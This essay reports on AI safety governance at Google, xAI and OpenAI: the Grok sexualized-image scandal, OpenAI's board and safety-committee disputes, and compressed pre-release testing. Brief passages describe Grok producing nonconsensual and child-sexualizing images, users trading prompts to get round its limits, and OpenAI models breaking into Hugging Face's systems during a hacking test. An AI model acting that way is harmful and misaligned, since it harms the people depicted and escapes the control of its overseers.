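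Google explained that the release was experimental. That April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already done safety testing and red-teaming and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

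For three weeks, people were using the model while nobody outside Google could check its testing, though the late report doesn't mean that the tests were poor. In 2023, Gennai had argued that reviewers should not say whether to launch because the product was an "experiment." Two years later, Google used a similar label to explain why it had not yet published its results. The public could use the product in both cases. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which leaves some room for argument about what counts as an experiment.

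### Warnings about Grok's image tools

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promised a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. The company merged with Musk's social network, X, in 2025. SpaceX acquired it in 2026, and it is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

In the spring of 2025, xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and violent material. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained a copy for their Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer the advice had changed, according to two people. Someone who worked with the image generator often saw requests to undress a person in a photograph, and estimated that Grok complied about 90%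 of the time. This is one anonymous person's estimate, not a formal test, but it suggests that some staff knew about the problem months before the public did.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X normally found images of child abuse by matching them against a database of known illegal pictures. A picture that Grok had just edited would not be in the database, so this check would not automatically catch it. The safety teams also had trouble figuring out which team at xAI to contact.

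xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, two of the newspaper's sources said, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior.

Musk reportedly wanted fewer restrictions on Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a January 2026 CNN report by Gold, cites a source who said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". The source said that at a meeting in late 2025, Musk "was really unhappy" about limits on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. A second source said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including to Musk. xAI sent its automatic reply to journalists, "Legacy Media Lies", when CNN asked for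 comment.

Around the time of that meeting, three of the people responsible for safety announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training and on reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior. Gold gives no reason for their departures, and the timing alone can't establish that they left in protest.

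Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon had a leadership role, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, he claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's instructions. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

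Both accounts could be true. Kim's complaints ranged from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction, and someone may want tests for those dangers but still consider limits on sexual images prudish. If so, Grok's safety staff were getting different messages from leadership depending on the kind of harm. Kim is also suing for money and now runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so he has a stake in being believed.

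### The images and the restrictions

In December 2025, xAI made Grok's image editing available throughout X. Users found they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas. Of those showing people, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing. About 2% of the images appeared to show people aged 18 or younger.

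The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million such images of women.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement and the nonprofit's estimate could both be true, because an image can be sexualized without showing nudity. He also said that Grok refused illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixed the bug if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected. Some users traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits, but many simply asked Grok for the images.

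Some news stories quoted an apology from Grok. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, and that xAI itself had issued no acknowledgment.

The restrictions came after a public outcry. On January 9, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. Five days later, xAI announced it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to all users, including subscribers. xAI promised similar limits in the app where the law required them, but Siddiqui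 and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images there afterward. In January, California's attorney general also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations.

These limits were technically possible before the launch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. The scan slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. xAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December, and Musk boasted about its rise in the app store rankings during the scandal.

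### The company's reply and its safety team now

SpaceXSI gave a fuller reply in November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued. In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends or otherwise acts against accounts and notifies the police. In the statement as Rankin reports it, the company does not say whether staff had warned it beforehand.

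Ba, who had led both research and safety, left in February 2026. The next day Musk reorganized the company around four areas, none of them safety: the chatbot and its voice product, coding, Imagine, and software run by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes his message to staff: "What matters is velocity and acceleration." *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

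Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, and that he did not want a "fake department with no power" meant to calm outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest cars and rockets.

After the scandal, the company nevertheless advertised several safety jobs, along with one for a manager to handle requests from law enforcement. In June 2026 it was offering a salary of up to $440,000 for an engineer to work on "Imagine Safety", according to xAI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). It is hard to tell from an advertisement how many people the team now has, or whether they can delay a launch.

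Outsiders have also had trouble getting answers. In October 2026, SpaceX skipped a New York City Council hearing on AI safety despite a subpoena, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sent representatives. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) reports that the company agreed to appear after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

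### A formal review and a small team

Musk's remark about fake departments describes Google in 2023 rather well. Google had a team of reviewers, a written assessment and a council of executives, but the reviewers still could not get a recommendation past their own manager. But when safety is everyone's job, it may be unclear who should receive a warning, as X's safety staff found with xAI's teams.

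Google's procedure required two people to write an assessment, so journalists could later ask who had changed it, and a named manager had to explain why. At xAI, staff seem to have raised their warnings in meetings and messages, and no executive has had to publicly explain rejecting a particular warning.

| Case | Documents and recordings | Anonymous testimony | Named people, companies and court filings |
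|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Screenshots of employees' comments; recording of Gennai describing Walker's instructions | Reviewers advised against release; Gennai removed the advice and played down the risks | Gennai corrected errors, added risks and escalated the analysis |
| Grok | Waiver for staff who trained the model | Staff warned X's management and Musk; Musk objected to limits on Imagine | Kim's allegation that Ba rejected safety measures; SpaceXSI's statement that it acted promptly |

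For both companies, documents establish the mood and the direction of the product, but the evidence that managers overruled objections comes from people's accounts. The evidence about Bard is stronger because Gennai's own explanation confirms that she changed the assessment, while the claim about Musk's meeting comes from one person.

The state lawsuits add less support than their number suggests. Virginia's and Oregon's draw heavily on news reports, as Rankin notes, so they partly repeat the same testimony. New Mexico sued on December 1, 2026, and alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company that Grok was prone to producing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement gives no dates for these warnings, and it matters a great deal whether they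 came before or after the December launch. If the case goes forward, the state can demand the messages.

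## OpenAI's board and the approval of GPT-4 products

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's directors learned late or by chance that some products built on the GPT-4 model lacked required safety approvals. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within five days.

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI at the time. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not to investors. Much of the sworn evidence about what the directors knew comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who accused OpenAI of abandoning that mission. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. Musk owned a competing AI company, and his lawyers had an interest in making Altman look untrustworthy, so the testimony they chose to present was not a neutral sample.

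### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and could build its models into products such as the Bing search engine, so either company might be the first to release a new model to the public. Together they created the Deployment Safety Board to approve releases. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company. The two companies seem never to have published the safety board's rules, so outsiders can't easily judge exactly which products needed its approval.

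The joint safety board's members had no established method to follow. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then an OpenAI director, said in her deposition that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported her view that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Still, a review by the safety board meant that people outside the product team had at least looked at a release beforehand.

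### Three disputes over approval

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India, months before the model's public release and without the safety board's approval. According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, nobody told OpenAI's directors that the approval was missing until an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

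In June 2024, Microsoft told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. After the newspaper published that denial, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and said the safety board had approved them afterward.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified about the Indian test at the trial. She did not think it had posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent, according to the TechCrunch article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, the blogger thezvi made the graver claim that the behavior of Sydney, as Bing's chatbot was known, had entered the training data of later models and might have affected them permanently. That would be very hard to demonstrate. Campbell's worry is more persuasive, because a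 company that skips a review when little is at stake will find it harder to insist on one when a delay is expensive.

It is also unclear who broke the rule. In thezvi's summary, Altman allowed Microsoft to start the test. If Microsoft instead went ahead without his approval, Altman's failure was not telling the directors, which is less serious but still left them unable to do their job.

Around the same time, the directors were considering three additions to GPT-4 that Hagey calls "somewhat controversial". Altman told them that the safety board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and learned that only one had been approved, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from Hagey's book. Perhaps someone had misinformed Altman, or he assumed that two pending approvals would come through. Either way, the directors would have kept believing him if Toner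 had not checked.

The board had even less to check when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, because nobody told its members beforehand. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, who said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. In OpenAI's defense, it launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using a weaker model than GPT-4.

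The last dispute, in 2023, was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and concluded that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

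Murati had firsthand knowledge of both conversations, so her account is the best evidence that Altman misdescribed an approval. It does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without approval, and press accounts of the trial conflict on whether the model went through the review. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had accused Altman of lying about the matter in a memo to other directors. In his own deposition, in October 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether the review had taken place, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati without asking Kwon, and told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

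Skipping the review might have been defensible, and thezvi concedes that it was not a crazy idea, since GPT-4 was already on sale and Turbo was a variant of it. Organizations that test models have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. But if an executive decides this by citing legal advice that the lawyer says he did not give, others have no chance to debate the question on its merits.

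### What the directors held against Altman

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. In the fall of 2023, the independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, asked him to collect evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and devoted one of its many sections to the argument about GPT-4 Turbo.

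Other complaints had nothing to do with testing. Hagey reported that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's investment fund. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. Executives said he played them off against each other. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Fortune (2024) quotes her claim that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, which McCauley had never said.

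On November 17, 2023, the four directors removed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later testified that a pattern of behavior, rather than any single act, had led to the decision. In a 2024 podcast, she said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

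Altman disputes this. The Mendocino Voice reports that in court he refused to concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his removal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the removal to a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the board had been entitled to remove him but that his conduct did not require it to.

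This is closer to Toner's account than it first appears. She complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. She did not claim that they fired him because GPT-4 was dangerous. But the lack of trust matters for product safety too, because part-time directors who cannot trust the reports they get have no good way to find out whether a product is safe.

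OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale treated the missing approvals. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge it.

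The jurors in the trial did not have to decide who had approved what in 2022, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. They sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### Why the removal failed

The directors made Murati interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. In thezvi's reading of Hagey, they kept quiet largely to protect her, since so much of their evidence came from her. As a result, she could not explain the decision to the staff, though she was the person best placed to do so. She soon wanted Altman back. She testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and she also thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

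Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company was prepared to hire OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reports. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to remove Altman.

Campbell testified that she signed the letter because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, so it would be wrong to read the letter as a vote against safety. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Her answer is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it was unlikely to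 persuade people whose jobs and shares were at stake.

Sutskever said the process of removing Altman was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Within a week, Altman was chief executive again, and of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The directors had the legal power to replace the chief executive but could not make anyone work for the replacement. They also used their largest sanction for a problem that included some small failures, such as a missing approval for a product feature. Holding back one product until they had seen its approval would have been much easier to explain.

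### A committee with power over releases

In December 2023, OpenAI gave its directors a more limited power. The first version of its Preparedness Framework let the board reverse executives' decisions on releases, Tong reported for Reuters in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

In May 2024, OpenAI promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches". A week later it announced the Safety and Security Committee. Nover notes in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that the committee was to advise the directors on the risks of powerful AI, while OpenAI was already training its next model. Altman was one of the committee's first members but later left. He was an odd choice, since the committee was meant to oversee decisions that were ultimately his.

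The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and recommended, among other things, that the committee itself become independent. Altman left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The Decoder reports that senior management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that "along with the full board" it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. That phrase leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the board.

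In 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, several of which concern the committee.

The committee stays with the nonprofit. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, the committee can require measures that reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. So if Linnet's biology score falls below the threshold but the tests ran on an old checkpoint, the committee can still hold the model back without first proving that it is dangerous.

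The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must sit on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and, according to Fortune (2025), has access to the information its directors receive about AI safety decisions. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

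In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the reorganization, called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original plan but maintained that it was contrary to the nonprofit's mission. The coalition has since pointed out that the committee's right to approve the company's actions rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as being about "safety and security". OpenAI had also not updated the Preparedness Framework to mention the power to halt a release, so an employee who read only the framework would not learn of it.

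### The delays Kolter described

In an interview that Fortune carried in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. On May 12, 2026, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field (2026) reported the same testimony from the courtroom, and Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript at greater length. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

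The committee's delays have been publicly acknowledged, but Kolter did not name the models, and the public does not know how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee, or whether the extra time changed anything. His description would fit either a two-day delay to finish a report or a two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. It is also unclear whether both requests came before the 2025 agreements, when the committee's powers were weaker.

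The lack of pushback is similarly hard to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI's managers take the committee seriously, or that the committee asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. We may learn more from the informal requests, because a question such as "which checkpoint did you test?" can delay a launch without anyone having to accuse a colleague of carelessness.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of the committee permanently stopping a release, leaving aside GPT-6.1 Astra, whose cancellation has a separate history. The committee may have done so without the public knowing, since people outside the company would see little sign of an unreleased model and OpenAI has no obvious reason to publicize one.

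### What the committee can find out for itself

In 2022, OpenAI's directors relied for information on Altman's reports, Toner's questions and a chance meeting in a hallway. Kolter's committee has regular briefings and stronger rights, but most of its information still seems to come from the people it oversees.

Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. They work for the company, though, and their managers report to its chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to helping them. Under the 2025 agreements, the company must provide the nonprofit with reasonable personnel and resources at no cost, but this leaves the committee relying on the company for staff. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff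 for AI safety research. Taylor said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Kolter's right to observe the company's board meetings doesn't fully solve this, because that board also learns about models mainly from management. The two boards were also nearly identical. Courthouse News reported during the trial that all eight of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If managers leave a doubt about testing out of their presentation, Kolter can hear the presentation twice and still not know about the doubt.

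Managers may also be unaware of a problem. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. Staff had noticed agents communicating with each other as early as May but did not understand what it meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterward, but a committee that relies on briefings cannot learn about a problem before the people who brief it do.

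Employees could tell the committee directly, and some have tried. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed an open letter to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also wrote that Balesni, while still employed, had discussed with board members and top executives his work on keeping models' reasoning readable. At least some researchers could therefore reach directors without resigning. The three asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, which suggests that they did not think employees could take this for granted.

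The outside assessors that OpenAI began embedding in the company in November 2026 might become another source, provided that executives don't edit their findings before the committee sees them. The committee also gained a member who can ask harder technical questions when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined it and the nonprofit's board in September. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment meets a requirement in the 2025 agreements that at least one director besides Kolter serve only the nonprofit.

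Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed how uncertain these estimates were. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

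The two formal delays do not yet meet that standard, since nobody outside OpenAI can check what they achieved. The agreements require the company to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the first report when and how the committee delayed or halted a release, and what managers told the committee about safety incidents as they happened.

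## Shortened testing at OpenAI: GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, about two weeks before it announced the Safety and Security Committee. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, and staff had one week to test the model for catastrophic risks. Eleven months later, people familiar with the testing of o3, a model built for harder reasoning problems, said some testers had less than a week. Both times, OpenAI acknowledged that it had moved quickly but maintained that the tests were good enough.

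### One week for GPT-4o

The fullest account of the GPT-4o tests is a Washington Post article from July 2024. Three people spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risks, also spoke anonymously and gave a version more favorable to the company. In both versions, the tests took a single week and the schedule was tight.

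OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date. In April the representative realized that the time for testing would be short and spoke with the leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start work as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to analyze the results.

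Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party. One of the Post's sources complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

The fallback plan is more informative than the party, since a company can cancel a party and many employees expected the model to pass anyway. The plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date even if the new version failed, which removed some of the temptation to explain away a bad result. But it covered only an alarming result and did not help testers who hadn't finished their work by the launch date.

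In October 2024, Kahn, Goldman and Hays reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that teams had nine days for GPT-4o's safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. (The single week reported by the Post may refer only to the catastrophic-risk tests.) Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to make its announcement before Google's developer conference started on May 14. Kahn and colleagues' sources said the testing was not completely finished or verified by the launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to release.

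The objection therefore went to the chief technology officer, who turned it down. Neither account mentions an appeal to Altman or the board.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed", and afterward the team had said, "Let's not do it again." Those two statements are compatible if his complaint was about the strain on his colleagues, but they are harder to reconcile with Fortune's source, who said some of the work was still incomplete.

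OpenAI's own documents don't fully resolve this. The company describes a final round of catastrophic-risk tests before the launch, but the *GPT-4o System Card* dates outside red-teaming from early March to late June, more than a month past the launch. Some of the later work may have concerned features that OpenAI had held back, which would make the overlap much less troubling. On May 21, OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had helped, while the system card gives more than 100, so some of them probably started after the launch. METR, the outside evaluator, published its report on GPT-4o on August 7, according to the list in its *Evaluation reports*.

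William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. He left before GPT-4o launched, so his remark is evidence that the problem was older. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, resigned days after the launch with a similar complaint.

### The persuasion result

Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk, and the worst rating became the model's overall rating. The company had promised to release a model only if its overall rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower.

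OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for everything else. To measure persuasion, OpenAI had people read articles by GPT-4o or talk with it about political topics, then compared how much their opinions changed with the effect of articles by professional writers. Siasat's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text* quotes the results. The model was not more persuasive than the human writers overall, but it was in three of 12 comparisons, which put its text abilities slightly above the threshold for medium. Its voice was rated low, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips made by humans.

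According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that the risk might really be high. The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of this earlier, and Kahn and colleagues confirmed it with several people. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk, and that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely.

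OpenAI could well be right about the flaw. A borderline medium and a high are almost a full level apart, so at least one of the measurements must have been quite wrong, and nothing public shows which. The argument from safe use is much weaker, because someone whom a chatbot talks into a conspiracy theory is unlikely to report it, whereas the police may eventually hear about a weapon that a chatbot helped someone build.

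With another month, the researcher's result and the alleged flaw might both have come to light before the launch, and the Safety Advisory Group would have had to decide which test to believe. Because the schedule was short, OpenAI instead considered the question when the product was already in use and accepting a high rating would have meant admitting that it had broken its own rule. Even honest people can judge evidence badly in that position.

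*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI said this was because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The company still bans using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse. Its 2026 governance document brought manipulation back as a risk, but a researcher with the same result today could not cite a persuasion threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

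### The promise of more time

OpenAI promised more testing time eight days after the GPT-4o launch. Its next major release was o1, the predecessor of o3, on September 12, 2024. One source told Kahn and colleagues that many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, and that their objections were overruled. Some staff considered it too inconsistent and not safe enough. The source said Altman pushed for a quick launch, largely to impress investors, and the team that normally refines a model before release was still refining o1 afterward.

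OpenAI replied with a statement to Fortune from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's new safety committee. They said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that the company had delivered o1 safely. Their support matters somewhat because the committee was supposed to be independent by then. But the parts of the statement that Fortune quoted did not address how long the tests had lasted.

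METR had tested a preview version of o1 and found no abilities beyond those of the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. A little work on the software around the model had improved its performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable, so more time would probably have raised the scores further.

### Days instead of months for o3

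In April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests (article reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Eight people familiar with the process told Criddle that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that used to take several months, and some testers had less than a week with o3. Criddle's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

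By comparison, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the best single piece of evidence that testing time matters, because a team that stopped after a week, or even a month, would have missed them. The article does not name the capabilities.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The company said testing periods were shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. It also said it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

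OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* says METR's work took 15 days. Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* quotes METR as saying "only three weeks", which matches if OpenAI was counting working days. Either figure is longer than the "less than a week" that some testers reported. This doesn't refute the Financial Times article, which said only some testers had so little time, but it shows that at least one had longer.

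METR was not satisfied with three weeks and warned that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal more abilities or lead to other relevant observations. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying it tested o3 with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected better scores with more effort. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but o3 had already exceeded METR's projections from earlier models.

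Among the other evaluators, Apollo Research looked for deception, Pattern Labs tested hacking ability, and the American and British government institutes had early access. OpenAI doesn't say how many days any of them had.

The dispute also covered testing that OpenAI had left out. The company had committed to building customized versions of its models to see how severely they could be misused, for example by training a model further on specialized virology data. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, an earlier model, gave results for a customized version of only GPT-4o. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities according to his Lawfare profile, said that skipping this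 work could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks of their models.

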